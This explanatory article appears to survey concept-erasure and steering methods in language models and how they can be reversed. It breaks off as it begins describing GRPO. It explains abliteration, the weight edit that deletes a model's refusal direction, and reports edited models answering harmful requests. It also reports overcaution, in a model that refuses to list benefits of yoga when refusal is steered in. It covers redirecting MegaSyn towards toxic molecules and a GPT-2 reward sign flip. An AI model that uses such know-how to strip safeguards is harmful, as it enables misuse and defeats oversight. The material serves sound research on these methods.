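# Concept-removal methods run in reverse to insert content or remove safeguards

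## How a concept is found, removed and added inside a model

Concept removal is a family of techniques for making an AI model stop representing or producing something its developers or users do not want, such as a job applicant's gender, an artist's style, dangerous knowledge or a habit of flattery. The simplest techniques use only school geometry. Early work mostly targeted social bias in language software, and later work turned to safety. Many of the techniques can also be used in reverse. A method that locates a concept well enough to delete it can often strengthen it too, and a method for deleting hazards can be used to delete a safeguard.

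### Weights, activations and safety training

A language model is a very large formula for predicting the next piece of text. Its weights are the numbers in that formula, often billions of them. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one user to the next. The model splits incoming text into short pieces and passes each piece through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one piece of text. Activations are temporary and differ from sentence to sentence.

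Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, describe the stack of layers as a running sum, in which each layer computes a contribution from the current list, adds it to the list and passes the result to the next layer. Whatever one layer adds stays in the list for later layers to use, so a researcher who changes the list partway through changes the input to every later layer.

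To build a chat model, developers first train a base model to continue text of every kind. They then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful ones. Training it to refuse harmful instructions is called safety training. This adjusts the same weights that encode grammar and geography and doesn't add a separate safeguard.

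Reading or altering a model's activations requires access to its weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, run it, record its activations, change it and share the changed copy, and the developer cannot recall it. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and outsiders can only exchange text with the model, so only the company's staff can read or alter its activations.

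### Finding a direction

A direction is a vector in activation space along which a concept varies. Activation space has one axis for each number in the list of activations. For example, film reviews can vary along a sentiment direction, with glowing reviews towards one end and scathing ones towards the other.

To find the direction, researchers collect inputs that have the concept and similar inputs that lack it. They run the model on both sets, record the activations at one layer, average each set and subtract:

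d = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

Dividing d by its length gives a unit direction, r. Suppose a toy model's activations have only two numbers each, and that positive reviews average (1.5, 2) while negative ones average (−1.5, −2). The difference d is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r = (0.6, 0.8). The component of any new activation x along r, written r·x, is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. A review with x = (4, 1) has the component 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, which is further in the positive direction than the average positive review's 2.5.

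Subtraction works because irrelevant differences between the reviews, such as their length, the film and the names in them, appear equally on both sides and cancel. Any that appear more on one side end up in the direction. If all the positive reviews had been about comedies, r would be partly a comedy direction. The name a researcher gives a direction is therefore a guess. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the blog post that preceded their paper, that their directions may stand for some other concept, or for nothing a person could interpret.

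*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) used five methods to find sentiment directions in small open models, and the results largely agreed. In GPT-2, the difference of averages and the weights of a trained classifier had a cosine similarity of 99.1%, where 100% means the same direction and a random one scored about 0.5%. The researchers then swapped only the sentiment component between a positive and a negative text and counted how often the model's output flipped. With the difference of averages, it flipped in 82% of template sentences but in only 17% of phrases from real film reviews. With a direction trained to cause such flips, it flipped in 53.5% of the real phrases. The difference of averages therefore finds something real but misses a good part of how a model handles sentiment in natural prose.

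Even so, taking the difference of averages remains a standard method. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists alternatives, from a single contrasting pair of prompts to classifiers trained on separate parts of the network, but uses the difference of averages for its own experiments. Researchers have changed models' refusal, personality, factuality and expressions of uncertainty this way, though *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) still calls the precise reason it works unclear.

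### Ablation, addition and reflection

Once r exists, three operations follow from it. Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along r. Addition puts in a fixed multiple of r, and when someone adds or subtracts a direction like this while the model runs, researchers speak of steering. Reflection carries the activation to its mirror image on the other side of neutral. For the warm review, the part along r is 3.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.92, 2.56), and the rest is arithmetic:

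| Operation | Formula | Result for x = (4, 1) | Component along r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x | (4, 1) | 3.2 |
| Ablation | x − r(r·x) | (2.08, −1.56) | 0 |
| Addition, with a = 2 | x + a·r | (5.2, 2.6) | 5.2 |
| Reflection | x − 2r(r·x) | (0.16, −4.12) | −3.2 |

Ablation subtracts the part along r once, and reflection subtracts it twice. All three leave the remainder, (2.08, −1.56), unchanged, which ideally encodes the plot, the grammar and everything else in the review.

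*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) expresses both ablation and reflection with one formula, x − β·r(r·x). At β = 1 the concept disappears, at β = 2 it flips, and beyond 2 the opposite becomes stronger than the original was. The formula also implies that a negative β amplifies the concept, so β = −1 would double the review's warmth to 6.4. The same operation can therefore remove a concept or amplify it, depending on β. Scaling a concept this way still differs from adding it, because a perfectly neutral text has a component of zero and no value of β changes it, whereas addition shifts every input by the same amount whether or not the concept was there.

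Reflection swaps two concepts in both directions. Gaintseva and colleagues used it to turn horses into motorcycles in an image generator. On prompts for a horse, the score for how well the picture matched "motorcycle" rose from 49.1 to 69.5, as intended. But on prompts for a motorcycle, that score fell from 70.7 to 52.9, and the horse score rose. Their own method avoids this by mapping one concept onto the other in one direction only.

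Real language models respond roughly as the toy does. Tigges and colleagues started from the opening of an enthusiastic film review and added larger and larger negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The continuations grew steadily more negative without becoming nonsensical. When the researchers ablated the direction, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at labelling real reviews. Running both tests is good practice because they answer different questions. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) explains that addition tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour needs it. The paper treats the single direction as a special case, since a behaviour may occupy several directions at once. The formulas then apply to all of them together.

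In the toy example, a component of zero means "neutral" only because the two averages are symmetric around the origin. Real activations are rarely symmetric in this way, so plain ablation can leave every input looking slightly positive or slightly negative.

### How research on erasure produced its own mirror image

The formulas come from work on concept erasure and were later used in chat models. Concept erasure tries to change a model so that it no longer represents or produces a chosen concept. Much of this work used gender as a test case, because employers and lenders might use language software on biographies and applications.

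Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*. They train a linear classifier, which predicts the concept from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, and ablate the direction formed by its weights. They then train a new classifier on what is left and ablate its direction too, repeating until no linear classifier beats guessing. After 35 rounds on a set of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words), a classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated and female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%.

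A year later, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) ran the same method in reverse. Their paper, *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, tests whether BERT, an early language model from Google, uses grammar when it fills in a missing word. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb belongs to the skater, so it should be "is". A reader who wrongly thought the gap was inside the clause about the officers would write "are".

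Their method, AlterRep, uses INLP to find the directions that separate words inside such clauses from words outside them. INLP would delete the components along those directions, but AlterRep keeps them and sets their sign. It flips only the components that lie on the wrong side, and a multiplier makes the push stronger or weaker. Plain reflection flips components whichever side they lie on, which is why it turned the motorcycles back into horses. When the researchers pushed the gap's activation to "inside the clause", the probability of the wrong verb rose by up to 14 percentage points. Pushing it to "outside" helped by at most 2 points overall, because BERT was usually right to begin with, but by up to 16 points in the sentences it had been getting wrong. Random directions produced no such pattern. The researchers could set the concept to either value without retraining BERT, using only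 the classifiers that would have served to erase it.

That experiment had a purely linguistic purpose and tested only one grammatical feature in a family of small models. But it used the same directions to delete the feature and to insert it, which shows that removal methods can, in principle, be reversed.

Later work made the erasing simpler and more exact. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, replaced the 35 rounds of INLP with one projection along the difference of averages. It hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, then proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a concept if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept, which explains why one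 projection can be enough. A linear classifier's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average. If the groups share one average, the classifier gives them the same output on average, and for the usual (convex) ways of scoring errors, variation around that average can never lower its average error. In the toy model, ablation sends both (1.5, 2) and (−1.5, −2) to (0, 0), so the equal-average condition holds.

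LEACE also keeps the change as small as possible. It subtracts the overall average, which deals with the off-centre problem, and rescales the space so that activations vary equally in all directions. It then finds the part that correlates with the concept and converts that part back to the original scale before subtracting it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this removes at most one direction for a concept with two values. Belrose and colleagues tried LEACE on BERT's representations of short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted professions from them fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap in its hit rate between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

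Erasing and steering are closely related. Gaintseva and colleagues proved that plain ablation along the difference of averages is the same as LEACE when activations already have an average of zero and equal, uncorrelated variation in every direction. They also proved that, under the same conditions, reflection is the smallest change that reverses a concept's correlation with the activations. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) started from steering. In *Representation Surgery*, they argue that erasing toxicity is the wrong goal for a text generator, because a model that cannot tell toxic text from harmless text may well produce more toxic text. The goal should be to push activations towards the harmless side. They derived the smallest such push that makes the averages match, which is a shift by the difference between the two averages. If the two are swapped, the same derivation gives the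 smallest push towards toxicity.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) combine concept removal and steering in one network. An encoder removes the concept from an activation, and a decoder rebuilds the original from the result plus a label for the concept. Given a different label, the decoder produces the activation that the input would have had with the other value, without further training. The researchers write that no earlier erasure method offers this, which is slightly unfair to AlterRep. They acknowledge in their ethics statement that, besides steering away from a concept, the decoder "can also steer toward one, including toward undesirable behavior". In their toxicity experiments, they steered only away from toxicity.

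### Three kinds of reversal, and recovery attacks

Reversal means using a removal or safety method with the opposite sign, a different target or the opposite objective. These three kinds take different amounts of work and need different defences, though people tend to group them together.

Reversing the sign keeps the same direction and changes only its coefficient. One person might subtract a sentiment direction to make product reviews less gushing, while another adds it to make them more so. AlterRep works this way, as does changing β from 1 to 2, and some erasure methods for image generators can be reversed similarly. The reversal takes almost no extra work because whoever published the removal method has already done the difficult work.

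The operation x − r(r·x) removes the component of x along r, whether or not r is worth removing. A developer might use it to ablate a direction for rudeness, and a user with a set of polite replies and a set of blunt ones can ablate politeness with the same line of code. Ablating the direction for refusal removes a safeguard instead of a hazard. Each new target requires new example sets and a new search for the direction, but the method stays the same.

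Researchers can reverse a removal method that relies on training by training towards the opposite objective. Before projection became popular, they often erased a concept by training a classifier to predict it from a network's activations while training the network to make the classifier fail. Reversing one sign trains the network to make the classifier succeed, so the concept stands out more than before. This takes data and computing time, and reversing the sign can cause a further problem. A training loss usually has a lower bound but no upper bound, so a run that maximises what the original run minimised can keep damaging the model indefinitely. Swapping the labels, for example so that training favours casual answers over formal ones instead of the reverse, leaves a sensible target to train towards.

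A recovery attack, by contrast, gets an erased concept back out of a model, which shows that the erasure was incomplete. In the INLP experiments of 2020, linear classifiers could only guess at gender after the 35 rounds, but a small nonlinear network that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on the same vectors recovered it with 85.0% accuracy. The vectors still contained information about gender, in a form that a weighted sum could not detect. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this, since INLP is designed to protect only against linear classifiers. Erasure can also be incomplete within subgroups. Gender may be undetectable across a whole set of biographies but still detectable among the nurses.

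Better removal protects a model against recovery, which exploits incomplete removal, but not against reversal, which depends on removal working well. A perfect eraser would stop every recovery attack but would still give anyone an excellent direction for adding the concept to another copy of the model. Simai and colleagues did not set out to show this, but in their theory the conditions that guarantee complete erasure also guarantee exact steering, given one mild further assumption.

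### What the operations cannot do

Ablation discards information, so the original activation can't be recovered from the output alone. For example, a second, mildly negative review has y = (1.48, −2.36), whose component along r is −1. Ablating it gives (1.48, −2.36) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.08, −1.56), the same point as the warm review. Every activation on the line through that point in the direction of r ends up there, so the result doesn't show which one was ablated. Any linear operation that hides a concept from linear classifiers has to lose information. If another linear operation could undo it, a classifier could include that step in its weighted sum and find the concept again. Addition and reflection lose no information. Subtracting 2r undoes the addition and reflecting a second time undoes the reflection, and both return (4, 1).

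Losing the original point protects less than one might hope, because someone who wants positive reviews doesn't need to know where each one started. Adding 2.5r, the average for positive reviews, to the ablated point restores the concept without recovering the original. The result, (3.58, 0.44), represents an ordinary positive review whether the text was warm or cool.

There is also a limit to how strongly a model can be steered. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards 50 different behaviours. As they increased the multiplier, the target trait grew, peaked at a low or moderate setting and then faded, while the answers became less coherent throughout. Across all their trials, steered answers scored 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in the prompt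 instead. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, limited the damage in advance by choosing only settings that kept scores on selected benchmarks within a fixed bound, though abilities outside those benchmarks could still get worse.

A direction applies the same push to every input, so any detail in the output has to come from the weights. Strengthening the push can therefore only bring out what the model already holds. Bas and Novak's results fit this. Steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits, scoring 90.8 against prompting's 87.9, but for impersonating public figures such as Marie Curie it scored 51.4 against 89.1. The model evidently had the facts about Curie, since a prompt brought them out, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the shortfall. A single push seems too crude to bring out an organised body of knowledge, even when the model has it.

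Adding new facts to a model requires new data or a direct edit to its weights. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant false claims in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. A persuasive prompt got the model to use the false temperature in recipes and code, but the model often dropped the claim when challenged. Editing the weights directly tended to implant one aspect of a claim and leave the rest inconsistent with it. Further training on many invented documents that took the claim for granted worked best. The false belief then usually survived several rounds of argument with a second model, but it was much less robust for claims that contradict basic science, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

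## Deleting a model's refusal direction

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues took chat models that had refused nearly every harmful request in a test and ablated the refusal direction, and the models began to answer such requests. The permanent form of this edit is commonly called abliteration. It works on many open-weight models, but later studies found that it changes more than refusal, and researchers disagree about whether refusal is a single direction at all.

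### Adding refusal and taking it away

The experiments covered 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (weights). For each model, the researchers subtracted the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Doing this at different layers and text positions gave many candidate directions. They tested each candidate on a separate set of instructions and kept the one that best switched refusal off when ablated and on when added, while changing little else. Because they chose the direction partly for its effects, a difference taken at an arbitrary layer and position might not have worked as well.

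To test the effect of adding the refusal direction, the researchers gave the models 100 everyday instructions, which chat models normally follow. The models refused. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous without proper guidance. The added vector evidently produced a reason for refusing as well as the refusal, which suggests that the direction may carry some notion of danger.

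The ablation test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. One measure counted stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". For the other, a second model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was unsafe. The test included both because a damaged model can stop apologising and produce nonsense instead. Ablating the direction reduced refusals and increased unsafe answers.

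A smaller experiment suggests that the refusal direction also matters in unedited models. Adding certain strings of apparent gibberish to the end of a harmful request can make a chat model comply. In a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, one such string lowered the component along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left it high. The parts of the model that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the gibberish. Arditi and colleagues tested only one string on one model, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

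### From a run-time change to a change in the weights

Ablation at run time needs special code that intervenes at every layer. The researchers showed that a one-off edit to the weights has exactly the same effect. A layer produces its contribution to the running sum by multiplying some list of numbers u by a weight matrix W. Ablating the contribution gives

Wu − r(rᵀWu) = (W − r(rᵀW))u

so the same result comes from replacing W with W − r(rᵀW) in advance. Here rᵀW is a row of numbers, one for each column of W, giving that column's component along r.

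Suppose the sentiment direction is r = (0.6, 0.8) and W has the columns (2, 1) and (1, 3), whose components along r are 2 and 3. Subtracting 2r from the first column and 3r from the second leaves (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). For the input u = (2, 1), the original matrix gives (5, 5), and ablating r from that output gives (0.8, −0.6). The edited matrix gives (0.8, −0.6) directly. This edit is a rank-one change, because every column changes by a multiple of r.

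The edit has to cover every matrix that writes to the running sum, including the one that supplies the starting list, as well as any constants the layers add. Then no contribution has a component along r, so their total has none at any layer. The run-time results therefore apply to the edited model too.

The edit permanently changes the model's weights, but they keep their original size and format and run in the same software. Anyone who downloads them gets a model that rarely refuses, without having to find a direction or write any code. The edited file doesn't contain the row rᵀW that the edit removed, so restoring refusal requires the original weights or new training. Earlier methods of removing refusal required fine-tuning on examples of harmful answers. This method needs only the instructions, without the answers, and can be applied to a 70-billion-parameter model for an estimated computing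 cost of under $5.

The equivalence does not hold exactly for every design. Some Gemma and OLMo models rescale each number in a layer's output after the matrix produces it and before adding it to the sum (Young 2026, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*). If the rescaling doubles the second number, (0.8, −0.6) becomes (0.8, −1.2), whose component along r is −0.48 instead of zero, so part of the deleted direction returns. Correcting one method for this effect lowered refusal on all four affected models by 3 to 20 percentage points, but it also lowered one model's average benchmark score by 21.4 points.

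### What the system prompt changed

To compare the weight edit with other attacks, Arditi and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests. A classifier judged the attack success rate, the share of requests that a model answers instead of refusing. HarmBench's rules call for each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message, but the researchers also ran the edited models without it:

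| Model | Unedited, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |

The system prompt made little difference to Qwen and a very large difference to Llama 2. Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggest that this doesn't fully explain the gap and that the two families may respond differently to system instructions in general.

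The 79.9% figure for Llama-2 7B is the relevant one for misuse of downloaded weights, because whoever runs the model can leave the prompt out. The 22.6% figure applies where an operator controls the prompt and users can't remove it. The gap also complicates the claim in the paper's title. With the prompt in place, Llama 2 still failed to comply with most requests even though the refusal direction had been removed from every layer, so the written instructions must have affected its behaviour through some route that this direction doesn't control.

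### What the edit costs elsewhere

Arditi and colleagues reported that deleting the refusal direction did little harm to performance on other tasks. For the largest model in each family, scores on general knowledge, science questions and mathematics changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 points. Those models' scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. The researchers note that its questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where declining to go along with a claim is close to refusing.

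*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) found larger losses. It compared four tools on 16 models with roughly 7 to 15 billion parameters, though only three models had scores from before and after the edit. The largest loss and the largest gain on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both came from Yi-1.5-9B, which scored 70.89% before the edit. A tool that searches through many settings lowered the score by 18.81 points to 52.08%, while a tool that makes a single pass raised it by 1.51 points to 72.40%, a change small enough to be noise.

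Young suggests that the model's circuits for mathematics and refusal may overlap. The single-pass result makes that doubtful, because if they did overlap, removing refusal should have hurt the model's arithmetic with either tool. But the single pass may have removed less refusal, and Young's main refusal counts can't rule this out because they cover only the searching tool. Each result also comes from only one run. In Young's 2026 test, which used a later version of the searching tool, the average scores of 42 edited models over five benchmarks changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. A model can lose much more on a single test than on average, and one edited OLMo model lost 13.2 points on a programming test.

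Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it more competent. In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) gave small open models legitimate defensive-security tasks, such as spotting which change to a program fixes a flaw. Ablating one refusal direction raised the average score only from 0.46 to 0.50 out of 1, while compliance with harmful requests outside the authorised tasks rose from 0.10 to 0.47. Further training on authorised tasks raised the score to 0.87 and left harmful compliance at 0.13. The compliance rates are rough because they are based on only ten harmful requests, but most failures on the security tasks seem to have come from missing skill, not refusal.

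Ability benchmarks could also miss a change in a model's inclinations. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested for such a change with a task unrelated to harm. A Gemma model, a Qwen model and an abliterated copy of each predicted whether 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. All four received the same briefings and answered five times per stock and week, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The task was designed to be close to a coin flip, so a consistent difference between a model and its copy would reflect inclination, not skill. The unedited models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

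The abliterated copies predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. The study confirmed only this one of its three preregistered main hypotheses. The market rose over the period, but both copies were also more optimistic than their originals in the weeks when it fell. When asked to write a sentence against their own decision, the copies used fewer words of doubt. On a 0-to-1 scale, Gemma's average stated confidence fell by 0.008 and Qwen's rose by 0.109. If abliteration simply made models less inhibited, both should have become more confident, though Gemma's drop is tiny.

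These results come from one task, in Polish, with one assigned role. A single uploader made both abliterated copies, using a procedure that is not fully public. Fafuła did not compare them with copies given a random edit of the same size, so the extra optimism might come from losing the refusal direction or from any comparable change to the weights. The cause hardly matters to someone choosing a model, since the abliterated copy makes different decisions either way.

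The abliterated Gemma used in the study came with an outdated template for formatting its input, which garbled the instructions. Fafuła noticed, discarded that run and repeated it with the correct template. Anyone who compares a downloaded abliterated model with its original without checking the template may mistake the template's effects for those of abliteration.

### One direction or several

A model may have more than one direction that controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step until adding it caused refusal and ablating it removed refusal, with as little effect as possible on harmless answers. The directions they found lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less than the direction computed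 as a difference of averages, so part of the drop that Arditi and colleagues measured came from an imprecise direction.

They then looked for regions of such directions, called cones. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basic directions in which no weight is negative. If a and b are the basic directions, the cone contains a + b and 3a + b but not a − b. In all the models they tested, they found cones with up to five basic directions at right angles to one another. Directions sampled from the larger cones worked less reliably, especially in small models.

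Ablating one of two perpendicular directions can still affect the other. It leaves the component along the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers combine the activations nonlinearly. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. They therefore required that ablating either direction leave the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer, and still found several directions that met this stricter condition. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, ablating more of these directions together removed more refusal, and ablating four or more removed more than ablating the difference of averages.

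This is good evidence against a single mechanism. However, all the searches used the same example answers as targets, which the researchers had generated with the original refusal direction, and they acknowledge that this may have kept the directions from being fully distinct. A search like this can also find a direction that changes a model's behavior when manipulated but plays no part in its normal operation. To check for this, they trained strings of text both to suppress one of the independent directions and to make the model comply. The strings succeeded on 36% of harmful requests, so ordinary input can affect at least that direction.

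A model may refuse a request because it is dangerous, because the model lacks the information to answer, or because the task requires a body, such as tasting soup. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built 11 sets of prompts covering different kinds of refusal, including mistaken refusals of harmless requests. They found a direction for each kind in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the Gemma model, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were close to perpendicular.

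Adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests, but the wording of the refusals varied by direction. Some refusals mentioned safety or the law, while others were short statements of confusion or reminders that the model is not human. Ablating directions separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities.

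On a pool that mixed all the kinds of refusal, ablating the direction for any one kind usually turned fewer than a quarter of refusals into answers. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 87.1% into answers in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. Simple geometry suggests why. Suppose each kind's direction is the sum of a shared part and a private part of equal length, with all the private parts perpendicular to one another and to the shared part. Any two kinds then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, about what Joad and colleagues measured. Ablating one kind's direction leaves 71% of the shared part's length. Ablating the average of all 11 leaves only 29%, because the private parts largely cancel in the average. Real models are messier, but this is why a mixed direction can control many kinds of refusal even though no kind has exactly that direction.

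The dispute is therefore partly about two different claims. The first is that one well-chosen direction controls most safety refusals in many of the models tested, and the later work does not overturn this. The second is that models represent refusal as a single direction, which is too simple.

How far the refusal direction controls refusal depends on the model. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared ten open-weight models with abliterated copies, whose refusal direction had been deleted, on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. Six were versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose developers had put different combinations of safety material into the original training data. The versions trained only on filtered and rewritten text lost many of their refusals. Of the six, the version whose data also included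 labels marking harmful text and examples of refusal lost the fewest. Qwen3, one of the other four models, lost none.

Those results may reflect the method as much as the models. According to the paper, the researchers subtracted each set's own average from its activations and then took the direction of greatest remaining variation. Subtracting the averages removes the difference between harmful and harmless prompts that Arditi and colleagues measured, so the resulting direction could have little to do with refusal. The Qwen3 result is particularly doubtful, because in Young's 2025 comparison an abliterated 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 refused only 25 of 100 harmful requests.

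The largest recent comparison also found no uniform pattern. Young edited five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer model, and tested them on 972 harmful prompts. After direction-based edits, the newer model's refusal rate differed from the older one's by between −1.2 percentage points (Mistral Small) and +36.9 (OLMo). Ablating the plain difference of averages did not reduce refusal in Gemma-4-31B, which refused 89.3% of the prompts before the edit and 90.1% after. On the newer OLMo model, direction-based edits left refusal rates between 42% and 68%, while a broader edit that uses no direction and fits a change to each weight matrix left 10.8%.

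Young cautions against concluding that newer training spreads refusal over more directions, because the two kinds of edit differ in other ways and the rescaling in Gemma and OLMo partly protects those models from edits along a direction. Most of the results come from a single run, and repeated runs on two smaller models typically differed by about 9 points. Young also limited how far an edit could change a model, so someone without that limit might remove more.

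### Whether the model still registers harm

A model that refuses a harmful request presumably has to detect the harm first. The difference of averages mixes the signals for harm and refusal, because the harmful requests are also the ones the model refuses. Separating them requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

Young's 2025 paper cites a study by Zhao and colleagues which concluded that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusal) suppress the representation of refusal without altering that of harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues had found that a gibberish string suppressed their refusal direction, and noted that an earlier team had seen no such change in its measure of harmfulness. Zhao's conclusion would reconcile these results if Arditi's team was measuring refusal and the earlier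 team was measuring harmfulness.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extends Zhao's result. In GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.16. Ablating only the refusal direction would leave almost 99% of the harmfulness direction's length, so the harm signal should largely survive unless later layers disturb it, as they did in the experiments of Wollschläger and colleagues. Ablating a difference of averages that mixes the two signals would remove more of the harm signal.

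Evidence that models act on the harm signal is less consistent. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's judgements. It reversed 23% of a Llama model's judgements at first, but none in a stricter test that matched its strength to that of a random direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* examined four models and found refusal tied specifically to harm in two, though only one of those results was causal. In a third model, refusal depended on moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

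In Young's 2025 comparison, a search for stock refusal phrases counted 72.2% of abliterated models' answers to harmful prompts as compliant, while a trained classifier counted 95.7%. Most of the answers they disagreed on still included a warning or disclaimer but then complied. A model might write such warnings because it still detects the harm, or merely because it learned the phrases in training, and nobody can tell which from the text alone.

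## Running safety training backwards

Abliteration involves no training, but other reversals keep a whole training procedure and change only its goal. Developers often make a model safer by scoring its outputs and adjusting the weights so that higher-scoring outputs become more likely. The adjustment works the same way whatever the score measures, so the same procedure can make a model less safe if the score rewards harmful outputs. One of the best-known cases comes from drug discovery.

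### A molecule generator that rewarded toxicity

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses software called MegaSyn to propose new drug molecules. Other models predict each candidate's properties, and these predictions guide the search. MegaSyn normally rewards predicted activity against a disease and penalises predicted toxicity. In 2021 a Swiss conference on arms control invited the company to discuss how people could misuse such software, which its researchers had never considered. They then changed MegaSyn to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it.

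The company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, described the result in a 2022 article with Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi, which he reprints in his slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. In less than six hours on an in-house server, MegaSyn generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. They included known chemical warfare agents that were absent from the training data, and many new molecules predicted to be more toxic than the known agents.

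The researchers had pointed the search towards compounds like one well-known nerve agent, so its reappearance is less surprising than it sounds. The toxicity figures are predictions, and they deserve less trust because the new molecules were very different from those the predictor was trained on. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, or checked whether they could be made. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, treats the ease of the redirection as the finding, whatever the molecules' true toxicity. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, describe the experiment as a wake-up call but add that established agents are still easier to produce than new designs. Invernizzi, a member of the original team, co-wrote that paper.

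The article leaves out the details of the method, though its reviewers could see them. According to Ekins, the Swiss institute that organized the conference approved the text before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers then removed more material than the authors already had. Ekins notes in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that the company had not licensed MegaSyn to anyone. But similar open-source software is readily available, and the central idea can be explained in one sentence. In his slides, Ekins wonders whether the work should have been done at all.

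### A reversal by accident

Training can also run backwards by mistake. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a run that rewarded the language model GPT-2 for writing text that human raters liked. The run also penalized it for drifting too far from the original model's language, since a model trained only for reward may stop writing ordinary prose.

Then a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for strange text. Presumably the first flip had turned that penalty into a bonus and the second turned it back. The raters' instructions told them to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only fluent, sexually explicit text, which OpenAI called "maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training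 had finished.

A wrong sign in a model's objective does little harm if the output becomes unusable. Here the penalty still kept the language natural. MegaSyn similarly kept its reward for biological activity while its toxicity term flipped, so its output also stayed usable.

### Scoring answers against one another

The most thorough reversal of this kind for chat models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which developers commonly use to make models more helpful and better behaved. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs and needs no example answers. One round has four steps:

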